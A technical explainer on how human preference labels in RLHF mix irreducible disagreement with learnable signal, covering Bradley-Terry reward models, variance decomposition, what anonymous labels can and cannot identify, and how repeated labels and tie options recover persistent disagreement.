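# Separating irreducible disagreement from learnable signal in human feedback data

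## What a preference label records and why labels differ

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains AI language models on people's judgments of which answers are better. A person, called the annotator, reads a prompt with two responses, A and B, and picks one. The prompt and its two responses are called a comparison, and the recorded pick is a preference label. Developers collect tens of thousands of these labels and train a language model to write the kind of response that annotators pick.

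Annotators often disagree about the same comparison. Some want different things from an answer, some picture a different user behind the prompt, some misread, and some would pick the other response if they saw the pair again next week. The label looks the same in every case, even though collecting more labels would help with some of these causes and not others.

In a hypothetical comparison, a user asks how compound interest works. Response A explains it in three plain sentences, and response B derives the formula and works through an example. Of all the people who might serve as annotators, 70% would choose A and 30% would choose B. The share who would choose A is the comparison's preference rate, p, so here p = 0.7.

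### From labels to a trained model

Much later work followed the method OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt at a time. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each response a single score. It then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

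The contractors had not written most of the prompts. Their instructions were to infer what the user wanted and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor's guess could differ from what the user meant. The preference label records the contractor's choice but not the guess behind it.

The Bradley-Terry model connects labels to scores. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of the two responses. In the form that Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give, the chance that an annotator chooses A is

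P(A chosen) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A preference rate of 0.7 corresponds to a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Training finds the scores that make the observed labels most probable, so the gap for the compound-interest comparison settles at about 0.85 if there are enough labels and the model is flexible enough to fit them.

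The gap combines every cause of disagreement into one number. As Liu and colleagues point out, the standard model treats all annotators as sharing one preference mechanism. A gap of 0.85 can therefore come from a crowd in which everyone leans mildly toward A or from one split into two camps with firm, opposing preferences.

Reinforcement learning then enlarges the majority's advantage. For the usual objective (expected score minus the drift penalty), the best solution multiplies the language model's initial odds of writing A over B by e^(gap/τ), where τ is the weight on the penalty. With τ = 1, the odds rise by a factor of 2.3. With τ = 0.2, they rise by a factor of 69, and a model that used to write A and B equally often now writes A about 98.6% of the time. This is a good result if the 30% who chose B made a mistake, but if they had a student with an exam in mind, the model now serves that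 student badly. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, has the same problem because it uses the same objective and Bradley-Terry assumption.

### How often annotators agree

InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a second group that the team had not screened agreed 77.3% of the time. Two people flipping coins would agree 50% of the time. OpenAI's earlier *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports about 73% agreement.

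Recent figures are close to these. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), experts with at least a master's degree compared 5,651 pairs of long research reports, with three experts to a pair. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.428 overall, 0.503 for law and 0.348 for the arts. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals judged work products from their own occupations. They took over an hour per comparison on average and agreed 71% of the time. OpenAI used these judgments to evaluate models, not to train them.

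These numbers can't establish a trend or rule one out, because agreement depends heavily on which pairs people see. Lv's team deliberately kept the two best reports for each question, which made the choices hard. In the summarization work, researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest. They agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion can make people conform, but it can also reveal that they had understood the task differently, and a better-specified question might have prevented that kind of disagreement.

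A reward model can agree with human labels more often than two annotators agree with each other. Two independent annotators agree with probability p² + (1−p)², which is 58% for the 70/30 comparison. A model that always picks A agrees with a random annotator 70% of the time, and with the majority vote of three annotators 78% of the time. Lv and colleagues treat their 71.4% agreement rate as a practical upper bound for any model trained on their labels, and conclude from their own model's 65.7% that genuinely ambiguous pairs cause most of the remaining error. The agreement rate alone doesn't support that bound, because their test labels are also majority votes of three. If every pair in their data had the same degree of disagreement, a perfect model could reach about 92%. The ceiling drops to 71.4% only if annotators are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest.

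### Three sources of variance

Let Y be 1 when an annotator chooses A and 0 when the annotator chooses B. The variance of Y is p(1−p), which is 0.21 for the compound-interest comparison. The law of total variance, a standard identity in probability, divides that 0.21 by source. Let C be the context of a judgment, such as the user's purpose, and Z the annotator. Then

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | C]) + E[Var(E[Y | C, Z] | C)] + E[Var(Y | C, Z)]

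From left to right, these are the variance between contexts, the variance between annotators within a context, and the variance that remains within one annotator. The between-context part is large when the preference rate shifts with the user's purpose. The between-annotator part is large when annotators in the same context give different answers on average, even when asked repeatedly. The within-annotator part comes from one annotator answering the same question differently on different occasions in the same context.

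Very different populations can produce the same 70/30 split:

| What lies behind the split | Between contexts | Between annotators | Within one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A seven times in ten | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 70% of people always pick A, 30% always pick B | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Everyone picks A for a user who wants a quick answer (70% of cases) and B for a user with an exam | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
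| A mixture | 0.04 | 0.125 | 0.045 |

In the mixture, half of the judgments concern a quick answer and half concern an exam. For the quick answer, every annotator picks A nine times in ten. For the exam, half of the annotators always pick A and the other half always pick B. The preference rates are therefore 0.9 and 0.5, each 0.2 from the average of 0.7, and squaring that distance gives the between-context variance of 0.04. The within-person variance is 0.09 for the quick answer, and the between-annotator variance is 0.25 for the exam. Each context makes up half of the data, so these variances contribute 0.045 and 0.125 to the total.

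Annotators sometimes change their preference when they judge the same comparison again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 comparisons again after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time.

A disagreement's place in the table depends on what counts as context. Suppose a prompt doesn't state its purpose, and some annotators always imagine an exam while others never do. Each annotator would give the same answer if asked again, so the split looks like persistent disagreement, meaning variance between annotators in their average answers to the same comparison. If the data also recorded what each annotator imagined, the same split would belong in the context column.

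Splitting label variance into within-annotator and between-annotator parts does not isolate mistakes. A slip of the mouse adds to the variation within one annotator, while an annotator who misunderstands the instructions in the same way every time adds to the variance between annotators. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) define persistent disagreement by the same between-annotator variance, but are careful not to claim that all of it reflects a legitimate plurality of values.

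### The model's own error

None of this variance involves a model. A reward model adds an error of its own, which is the gap between the preference rate it predicts and the true one. Call the prediction q. For a single label the miss is Y − q, which equals (Y − p) + (p − q). Square it and average over many labels. The cross term vanishes, because Y − p averages to zero, and what remains is

E[(Y − q)²] = p(1−p) + (q − p)²

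*Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons* (2026) derives this split for any yes-or-no outcome. If a reward model predicts 0.9 for the compound-interest comparison, its expected squared error is 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25. Calculating the error directly from the labels gives the same total. The prediction is off by 0.1 for 70% of the labels and by 0.9 for the other 30%, and 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Improving the model can remove only the 0.04.

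Most of the loss on this comparison therefore doesn't depend on the model, and the total doesn't show what is wrong with the model. A model that predicts 0.5 also scores 0.21 + 0.04, though it favors neither response and the other model is overconfident. Accuracy doesn't reveal the error either. Models that predict 0.7 and 0.9 both pick A and match about 70% of the labels, but the overconfident model's score gap is 2.2 instead of 0.85, and that gap will affect reinforcement learning.

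Developers usually train reward models on log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed choice. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) explains that log loss splits in a similar way, with entropy in place of p(1−p) and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, in place of the squared gap. For a true rate of 0.7 and a prediction of 0.9, the expected log loss is 0.611 + 0.154 = 0.765, using natural logarithms.

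The agreement rates give a rough estimate of the floor. If two annotators disagree 27.4% of the time, as InstructGPT's did, p(1−p) averages half that, about 0.137. No reward model that sees only the prompt and the responses could get its average squared error on such labels below that figure.

### What "irreducible" means

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty about an outcome that remains even when its probability is known. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the probability itself. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone might give even odds in both cases, but they could settle the second by checking a dictionary.

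For a preference label, aleatoric uncertainty is the unpredictability of the next annotator's choice even when p is known to be 0.7. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about the value of p. Ten labels estimate p with a standard error of about 0.14, and a thousand reduce it to about 0.014, but the next label remains just as hard to predict. Epistemic uncertainty also differs from model error, since a model can be confidently wrong, though the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) uses "epistemic loss" for the part of the loss that comes from the model's imperfect predictions.

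The distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which is reducible, and aleatoric uncertainty, which is not, holds only for a fixed set of recorded features. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes of data points that overlap when plotted by one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. The overlap looked like chance because the second feature was missing.

The same can happen with the compound-interest comparison. Suppose that the 70% who chose A were all answering for a user who wanted a quick explanation, and the 30% who chose B were all answering for a user with an exam. If the record omits the user's purpose, each label has a variance of 0.21 that no model can eliminate. Adding the purpose separates the labels into two unanimous groups, with preference rates of 1 and 0, so the variance within each group is zero even though nobody's preferences changed.

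*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects the label but is not given to the reward model, including the annotator's identity, the objective, the day of the week and even momentary noise in a person's judgment. Each hidden context fixes the choice (or makes it a tie), and the preference rate is an average over these contexts. In the paper's example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from mostly high-income users to say less about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. The labels appear to show a majority preference with some dissent, but the users' incomes would explain the dissent.

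In that limit no disagreement is irreducible, but this is of little practical use because nobody can record momentary noise, and a model can't use a fact that applies to only one label to predict the next. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that more samples reduce epistemic uncertainty, while more features per sample reduce aleatoric uncertainty but can increase epistemic uncertainty. If a thousand labels are spread evenly over a hundred recorded purposes, each purpose has only ten, which brings the standard error back to about 0.14 wherever the rate is still 0.7. The purpose must also be available when the finished system answers a real user, or the model will have learned a distinction it can't apply.

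Some researchers would rather drop the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic". *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that they have come to carry too many meanings, and that a split into reducible and irreducible uncertainty makes sense once someone states how the training data arise. Stating this is useful for preference labels whichever terms one uses, because one can check a claim that disagreement is irreducible only if it specifies what information is given, such as the prompt and the two responses.

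More data of the same kind may not reduce even epistemic uncertainty. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a case in which a hidden bit decides the outcome at a point where no training data fall. Every training label is a coin flip unrelated to the bit, so no amount of training data helps determine it, although a single observation at the right point would. Preference data have a similar gap. A million more anonymous labels on the compound-interest comparison would give a precise estimate of p at 0.7, but Saravanan and colleagues prove that they would not show whether people hold firm, opposing preferences or each waver between the two answers. Distinguishing these cases requires asking the same people again.

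## What one anonymous choice per comparison cannot show

Reward-model training usually pools labels from many annotators and ignores who gave each one. If each annotator also judges a comparison only once, the labels show only how many annotators chose A and how many chose B. Saravanan and colleagues prove that these counts determine the preference rate but only loosely limit everything else about the disagreement.

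### A model with room for ties

In their model, a label is +1 for A and −1 for B. The judgment behind the label can also be 0, meaning the annotator has no strict preference. They might see a tie, want to abstain or think the two responses can't be compared. Because the interface still requires a choice, the label in this case is modeled as a fair coin flip.

Two numbers describe an annotator z on a given comparison. The first, a(z), is the chance that they have no preference (a judgment of 0). The second, m(z), is their average judgment, which equals the chance that they prefer A minus the chance that they prefer B. Someone who prefers A 60% of the time, prefers B 10% of the time and otherwise has no preference has a = 0.3 and m = 0.5. Since the three chances add up to one, |m(z)| cannot exceed 1 − a(z).

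Three quantities then describe the whole population:

- μ, the aggregate preference, is the average of m(z).
- τ, the persistent disagreement, is the variance of m(z) between annotators. (The previous section used this letter for the weight on the drift penalty.)
- α is the average of a(z), the share of judgments that are really ties or abstentions.

For the compound-interest comparison, μ is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The total variance is now 1 − μ² = 0.84 instead of 0.21, because changing the labels from 1 and 0 to +1 and −1 quadruples every variance.

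### Why the labels determine only μ

Take one annotator. Their coin flips average to zero, so their expected label is m(z). Averaging over all annotators gives an expected label of μ. A label has only two possible values, so its average fixes its whole distribution:

P(A chosen) = (1 + μ)/2

Neither τ nor α appears in this formula. If every label comes from a different, randomly drawn annotator, the labels are also independent. Two populations with the same μ therefore produce datasets with the same distribution, however large the datasets are.

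The value of μ does limit the other two quantities. Averaging |m(z)| ≤ 1 − a(z) over annotators gives the first inequality below. Since m(z) lies between −1 and 1, we also have m(z)² ≤ |m(z)| ≤ 1 − a(z). Averaging m(z)² ≤ 1 − a(z) over annotators and subtracting μ² from both sides gives the second inequality, with the variance of m(z) on the left.

α ≤ 1 − |μ|

τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

Every combination within these limits is possible. τ is 0 when all annotators are identical, with a = α and m = μ. τ is largest when the population consists of people who always prefer A, people who always prefer B, and a share α who never have a preference. Mixing these two populations produces every value of τ in between.

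An even split allows the most extreme differences. When μ = 0, all three of these populations produce 50% As:

- Everyone has a strict preference each time they look, but it is as likely to be for A as for B (τ = 0, α = 0).
- Half of the annotators always prefer A and half always prefer B (τ = 1, α = 0).
- Nobody has a preference, and everyone flips a coin (τ = 0, α = 1).

A developer should respond differently depending on why the labels are split. If everyone wavers, averaging over more labels is reasonable. If there are two firm camps, the model could give different people different answers. If nobody has a preference, the developer could offer a tie option or ask a clearer question. Anonymous labels can't show which case applies. Any test based on them alone returns "two camps" equally often whether there are two camps or everyone wavers. If it returns "two camps" 80% of the time, it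 is wrong 20% of the time when there are two camps and 80% of the time when everyone wavers. The two error rates always add up to 100%, so one of them is at least 50%.

For the compound-interest comparison, α can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.6 and τ anywhere from 0 to 0.84, though the ceiling on τ falls as α rises. All of these populations choose A 70% of the time:

| Population | α | τ |
|---|---|---|
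| Everyone prefers A on 70% of occasions and B on 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% always prefer A, 30% always prefer B | 0 | 0.84 |
| 60% always prefer A, 20% always prefer B, 20% have no preference | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| 40% always prefer A, 60% have no preference | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Everyone prefers A on 40% of occasions and otherwise has no preference | 0.6 | 0 |

In the fourth population nobody prefers B at all. The 30% of labels that favor B are all coin flips.

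Saravanan and colleagues simulated 143 populations across this region, drew 100,000 labels from each, and recovered essentially the same μ every time. The simulation illustrates the algebra but doesn't test it on real people.

The ambiguity shrinks as annotators approach unanimity. At a 95/5 split, τ can't exceed 0.19 and α can't exceed 0.1, and at 100/0 both must be zero. Anonymous labels reveal the least about the cause of disagreement when the split is close, which is also when the cause matters most. Asking the same annotators again would reveal τ, and letting them abstain would reveal α.

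### What a standard reward model learns instead

A standard reward model gives each response one score, so it has to combine conflicting annotators' preferences and doesn't estimate τ or α. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks responses by Borda count. A response's Borda count is its average win rate, the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative for the same prompt.

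The proof is short if we assume unlimited data and a model that can give any response any score. Training adjusts the scores until no small change improves the fit. At that point, the model's predicted average win rate for each response equals the observed one. Against a fixed set of opponents, the predicted win rate rises with the score, so a response with a higher observed win rate must have a higher score.

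Siththaranjan and colleagues checked this in a small synthetic experiment. They numbered the possible responses from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, a response's value to the annotator equaled its number. From 0.8 up, its value was either twice its number or zero, depending on a hidden coin flip. The average value therefore rose steadily across the whole range, but the win rate dropped sharply at 0.8. Response 0.79 beat 89% of the alternatives on average, and response 0.80 beat only 45%. The learned scores closely followed the win rate.

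Ranking by win rate and ranking by average value often agree, for example when hidden context adds an independent random amount to each response's value, drawn from the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every response. The two rankings can disagree when hidden context matters much more for some responses than for others, as in the college-admissions example, where information about the Pell Grant matters a lot to a minority of students.

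A reward model can rank responses differently from their average value even when the majority prefers the higher-value response in every pair. Suppose that 51% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, another 48% rank them B, C, A, and the last 1% rank them C, B, A. A majority prefers A to B and A to C. If the 51% care strongly about getting A, then A also has the highest average value. But the reward model scores B highest because B beats A 49% of the time and C 99% of the time, for an average win rate of 74%, while A's average is only 51%.

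### Why anonymous labels cannot reveal average reward

Average reward counts how strongly people feel as well as which response they prefer. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that no method can reliably learn the ranking by average reward from comparisons without information about the annotators. Siththaranjan and colleagues had proved a version of this result for people who always choose the response they like better. The newer proof also covers people who choose with some randomness, as in the Bradley-Terry model, where stronger preferences produce more consistent choices.

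Suppose everyone in two populations chooses between A and B according to the Bradley-Terry model. In the first population, everyone values A 0.85 points above B. In the second, 79.5% value A 2 points above B, and 20.5% value B 10 points above A. Both populations choose A 70% of the time, but the average gap favors A by 0.85 points in the first and B by 0.46 points in the second. Any method that uses only the labels must pick the same option for both populations, so it will be wrong about which option one of them values more on average.

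Shirali and colleagues pursued a smaller goal, correcting direct preference optimization for the variance in reward gaps between types of user. They prove that no estimator that minimizes an average loss over the data, as most practical learning methods do, can consistently estimate this variance from anonymous labels. Pairs of labels known to come from the same person would make consistent estimation possible.

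Their example about summaries shows what a standard method does with such data. Three equally common types of reader assign these rewards:

| Type of reader | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loves long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Loves short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Mildly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium has the lowest average, but it narrowly beats both short and long. When the choice is between medium and short, readers who love long summaries choose medium 73.1% of the time, because it is one point better for them. Readers who mildly prefer medium also choose it 73.1% of the time, and readers who love short summaries choose it 4.7% of the time. Averaged over the three groups, medium wins 50.3% of the time. By symmetry, it also beats long by 50.3% to 49.7%, while short and long tie.

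Strong preferences have little extra effect on win rates here because a probability can't go below zero. If the 4s in the table were 40s, the average reward of short summaries would rise to 13.3, but medium summaries would still win 48.7% of their comparisons with short ones.

The Bradley-Terry model reproduces all three of this population's preference rates exactly when the score for medium is 0.013 above the other two, so checking the model's fit would not reveal that this gap is wrong. Reinforcement learning then uses the wrong gap. Suppose a language model starts out writing the three lengths equally often, and the weight on the drift penalty is 0.2. After training on the learned scores, it writes medium summaries about 35% of the time. With the true average rewards, it would do so about 9% of the time.

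Medium's winning margin is so small that it would take about 25,000 labels on one pair to bring the standard error down to the same size, so a real dataset would look like a three-way tie. More seriously, the tied labels would not show the substantial difference in average reward.

How much this matters in practice depends on the population. Shirali and colleagues relabeled a dataset of chatbot conversations using three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and mid-length text. A reward model trained on the anonymous labels still agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, compared with 93.9% for one trained with labels from every type. For direct preference optimization, agreement was 67.4% with the anonymous labels and 71.7% with labels from every type.

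The choice of average reward as the target is also debatable. Shirali and colleagues favor it because, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards give the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the data. They accept that choosing the weights is a social and political question. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Bradley-Terry model also measures the strength of a preference by how consistently someone chooses, so a careful annotator with mild tastes can count for more than a careless one who feels strongly.

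### Why the sampled responses matter

A win rate depends on the opponents. In the example with rankings of A, B and C, B scores highest because it beats C almost every time. Without C in the data, A would score highest, even though nobody's opinion of A or B had changed.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, explain when this happens. The only information about preferences in comparison data is the preference rate for each pair. The Bradley-Terry model can represent those rates only if the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. When they do, enough data recovers the right rates regardless of how often each pair appears. The summary example meets this condition, but the A, B, C example is far from meeting it, because the odds of A over C should be about 103 to 1 and are 1.04 to 1.

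When the odds don't multiply, no set of scores can match the true rates for every pair. Training finds the scores whose predicted rates are closest to the true ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The scores therefore depend on how the pairs were sampled, and more data doesn't remove this dependence.

Small changes in sampling can change which response direct preference optimization ranks first. Shirali and colleagues consider two equally common types of user and three responses, X, Y and Z. One type gives them rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4. Y has the highest average reward, at 5. If X and Y are sampled equally often, direct preference optimization ranks Y first when Z makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but X first when Z makes up 4%. The ranking also depends on how noisy people's choices are. When all three responses are equally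 common, halving the effect of every reward gap on people's choices changes the top-ranked response from X to Y.

To see how common this is, Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated rewards for each answer from the responses of different groups. Because respondents had never judged pairs of answers, they used a choice model to calculate the win rates that various sampling distributions would produce. Changing the distribution could alter the ranking for 306 questions, or 20%, and the top answer for 136. In half of those cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability from one set of answers to another was enough.

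For language models, the candidate responses usually come from a model the developer is already training. A new version of that model can therefore change how the reward model ranks two old responses, even if no annotator's preferences change.

### How much depends on the assumptions

It is optimistic to assume that annotators without a preference choose as if flipping a fair coin. If they instead choose A with some unknown probability, the labels still determine how often people choose A when forced to choose, but they no longer determine μ, the share of annotators who strictly prefer A minus the share who strictly prefer B. With 70% of labels for A, μ could be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.7. At the low end, 30% of annotators prefer B, nobody prefers A, and the remaining 70% have no preference but always choose A, so the majority label is A even though everyone with a preference prefers B.

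Showing the responses in random order protects against annotators who click whatever is on the left when they can't decide, but not against those who pick the longer response.

The theorem also places no restrictions on how a person's tastes carry over from one comparison to another. Saravanan and colleagues show that any feasible values of μ, τ and α on different comparisons can occur together in one population. But real tastes do carry over, so someone who wants a short explanation of compound interest probably wants a short explanation of mortgages too. A dataset that links each annotator's labels would show this pattern directly. With anonymous labels, researchers can use the pattern only by assuming how tastes turn into choices.

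Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that even strong assumptions of this kind can leave the answer open. They assume that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, such as relevance and style, with only the weights differing between people. If half of the population has exactly the opposite weights to the other half, every comparison splits 50/50, just as it would if nobody cared about any of the features. Similarly, if 40% of a population share one taste, the labels can't show whether the other 60% are indifferent or consist of two halves with opposite weights.

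Parametric models can detect some other differences, but only by relying on an assumption about annotators' errors. Suppose all annotators prefer longer responses. When one response is 100 words longer, half of them choose it with odds of 4 to 1 and the other half with odds of 1.1 to 1, so together they choose it 66.2% of the time. At a difference of 200 words, the Bradley-Terry model squares each group's odds, and the overall rate becomes 74.4%. Under the same model, a single group that started at 66.2% would have reached 79.3%, so the shortfall looks like evidence of two groups. But a population of identical annotators would fit the data equally well if their errors followed a different curve, one that passes through 66.2% and 74.4%.

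Asking people to choose among three responses helps more. If half of the annotators want the longest response and half want the shortest, almost nobody picks the medium one, whereas indifferent annotators pick each a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that one such choice per person can determine the whole distribution of weights. The theorem assumes a logistic choice model, responses that vary enough in every feature and are shown independently of the annotator's tastes, and a distribution of weights without too many extreme values. One choice per person still can't show whether each person's weights are stable or change between occasions. If everyone's weights changed at random from day to day, the data would look the same, although there would be no persistent disagreement.

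Chidambaram and colleagues tested three-way choices on simulated users of three personality types, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice. With two options, their method predicted the preferences of the two opposed groups with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy, close to guessing. With three options, accuracy was 58.4% for both. Training with the true group labels and much more data gave 76.0% and 77.3%. Three-way choices recovered only part of the missing information, even though the simulated users followed the choice model that the method assumes.

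*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) fits a scale to each comparison but doesn't assume that the scale measures annotation noise, because disagreement can also come from an underspecified task or legitimate differences in preference. Differences in response length can change the fitted scale even when preference strength stays the same.

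## Repeated labels and variance components

Finding out why annotators disagree requires a different way of collecting labels. The previous section described a comparison by three numbers: the aggregate preference μ, the persistent disagreement τ, and the share α of judgments with no real preference behind them. Anonymous labels determine only the first. Other designs recover more:

| Design | What it determines | What it leaves open |
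|---|---|---|
| Many annotators give one anonymous label each | μ | τ and α |
| The same annotators label the comparison twice | μ and τ | α |
| Annotators may answer "tie" or "cannot say" | μ and α | τ |
| Every annotator judges every comparison once (a crossed design) | μ, and each annotator's general tendencies | α, and how much of the other disagreement would persist |

Saravanan and colleagues prove the results for anonymous labels, repeat labels and labels with a tie option. They also prove that repeats and a tie option together determine all three numbers.

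### What a second answer reveals

Suppose annotator z judges the same comparison on two occasions, giving labels Y₁ and Y₂, each +1 for A or −1 for B. Both labels average m(z), the annotator's average judgment. If the first answer has no influence on the second, the product Y₁Y₂ averages m(z)². Averaging over annotators and subtracting μ² gives the variance of m(z), which is τ:

Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = E[Y₁Y₂] − μ² = E[m(z)²] − μ² = τ

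An annotator's wavering is independent from one occasion to the next, so it does not contribute to the covariance between their two labels. That covariance comes only from tendencies the annotator has on both occasions.

Disagreement rates give the same result in a more convenient form. The product of two labels is +1 when they match and −1 when they differ, so its average is 1 − 2D, where D is the chance that they differ. For two different annotators the average product is μ², and for one annotator asked twice it is μ² + τ. Therefore

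D(different annotators) = (1 − μ²)/2

D(same annotator) = (1 − μ² − τ)/2

τ = 2 × [D(different annotators) − D(same annotator)]

For the compound-interest comparison, μ is 0.4, so two different annotators disagree 42% of the time. Suppose annotators who see the comparison again reverse their choice 18% of the time. Then τ = 2 × (0.42 − 0.18) = 0.48. The total variance is 0.84, of which 0.48 (57%) is persistent and 0.36 is within-person variation. This would happen, for example, if three-quarters of annotators chose A 90% of the time and the rest chose B 90% of the time.

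A model can learn the persistent part if each label comes with the annotator's identity. Without that information, the best forecast for any annotator is a 70% chance of A. Knowing the annotator's earlier label raises the forecast to 87% if that label was A and lowers it to 30% if it was B. Both forecasts move 57% of the way from the group's average label to the annotator's earlier label, because 57% of the variance is persistent. *PEBS* (2026), a method for calibrating reward models to individual annotators, uses the same kind of weight, which is the variance between annotators divided by the sum of that variance and the noise in one annotator's estimate.

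The disagreement rate between annotators and the rate at which annotators reverse their own labels must come from the same comparisons. InstructGPT's 27.4% disagreement rate and the 32% reversal rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* come from different comparisons and different people, and combining them would give a negative variance, which is impossible.

### Too few labels make disagreement look less persistent

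The obvious estimate of τ is the average product of the repeat labels minus the square of the estimated μ. With few labels per comparison, this estimate is too low on average, because random error in the estimated μ makes its square exceed μ² by an average of (1 − μ²)/n, where n is the number of labels used to estimate μ. With five labels on the compound-interest comparison, the excess is 0.84/5 = 0.168, so the estimate of τ averages 0.312 instead of 0.48. Adding more comparisons with five labels each doesn't help, because the bias is in the same direction for each one.

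Saravanan and colleagues correct this by replacing the squared estimate, m², with (n·m² − 1)/(n − 1). If four of five annotators choose A, then m is 0.6 and the corrected square is (5 × 0.36 − 1)/4 = 0.2 instead of 0.36.

Counting pairs of annotators gives the same correction. Four A labels and one B label make ten pairs, of which four disagree, so the disagreement rate is 0.4 and 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. Computing the rates from pairs and applying the gap formula therefore avoids the bias without a separate step.

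The corrected estimate is right on average but very noisy for a single comparison. With five labels, the corrected square can only be 1, 0.2 or −0.2, while the true value here is 0.16. A small study can estimate how much disagreement persists across a whole dataset, but identifying the comparisons that have it takes much more data.

### What can go wrong with repeats

The covariance identity assumes that an annotator's second answer is a fresh judgment. Annotators who remember their first answer and repeat it look more consistent than they are. If half of the annotators did this on the compound-interest comparison, the reversal rate would fall from 18% to 9% and the estimate of τ would rise from 0.48 to 0.66. If everyone did it, the entire variance of 0.84 would look persistent.

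Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, asked language models to score the same answers three times, but the service relaying the requests had stored the first replies. It initially returned identical copies in 99.8% of cases, which made the models look perfectly consistent.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reduces the influence of memory by showing annotators the same pair again after a substantial delay, with the two responses in reversed order. Annotators rated the responses' similarity on a five-point scale, and every repeated rating was within one point of the original. For overall similarity, ratings from two different annotators were that close in only 78.1% of cases. This suggests lasting differences between people, although a one-point tolerance hides small reversals.

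An annotator who always clicks the left-hand response seems to have a firm preference if repeated comparisons show the responses in the same order, and seems to contradict themselves if the order is reversed. The habit is the same in both cases, so an analyst needs a record of the order to recognize it.

A real change of mind biases the estimate in the opposite direction from memory. If one annotator in ten came to hold the opposite view before the second round, the reversal rate would rise to 24% and the estimate of τ would fall to about 0.35. Waiting longer weakens the effect of memory but gives annotators more time to change their minds. Both effects make reversals more common, so comparing short and long delays doesn't separate them. Asking annotators whether they recognize the pair, and why they changed their answer, would help distinguish the two.

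Even perfect repeated labels can't show whether raters disagree because they hold different values or because each consistently reads the question in their own way, such as always imagining that the user is a student with an exam. Both kinds of disagreement count toward τ. Asking the same raters again with the user's purpose written into the prompt could separate the two causes.

### A tie option as a measurement

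A second population fits the same repeat data. Suppose 52% of annotators always prefer A, 12% always prefer B, and 36% have no preference and flip a coin each time. The population as a whole chooses A 70% of the time, and the coin-flippers reverse half the time, so the overall reversal rate is again 18%. The repeat labels have the same distribution as before, although α is now 0.36 instead of 0.

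Letting annotators declare a tie distinguishes the two populations. The first gives 70% A and 30% B, while the second gives 52% A, 12% B and 36% ties. The share of ties is α, and the share choosing A minus the share choosing B is μ. With ties recorded, it no longer matters whether undecided annotators would favor one side if forced to choose.

A tie option alone doesn't show how people would answer a second time. With 52% A, 12% B and 36% ties, τ could be anything from 0 to 0.48. If τ is 0, every annotator has the same three probabilities, and each annotator's answers vary from day to day.

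If the question is repeated with the tie option available, the covariance between "no preference" answers on the first and second occasions shows whether the same people abstain each time. It would be 0.23 if a fixed 36% always abstained, and zero if everyone abstained on 36% of occasions. Repeats also show whether frequent abstainers lean toward A or B when they do choose.

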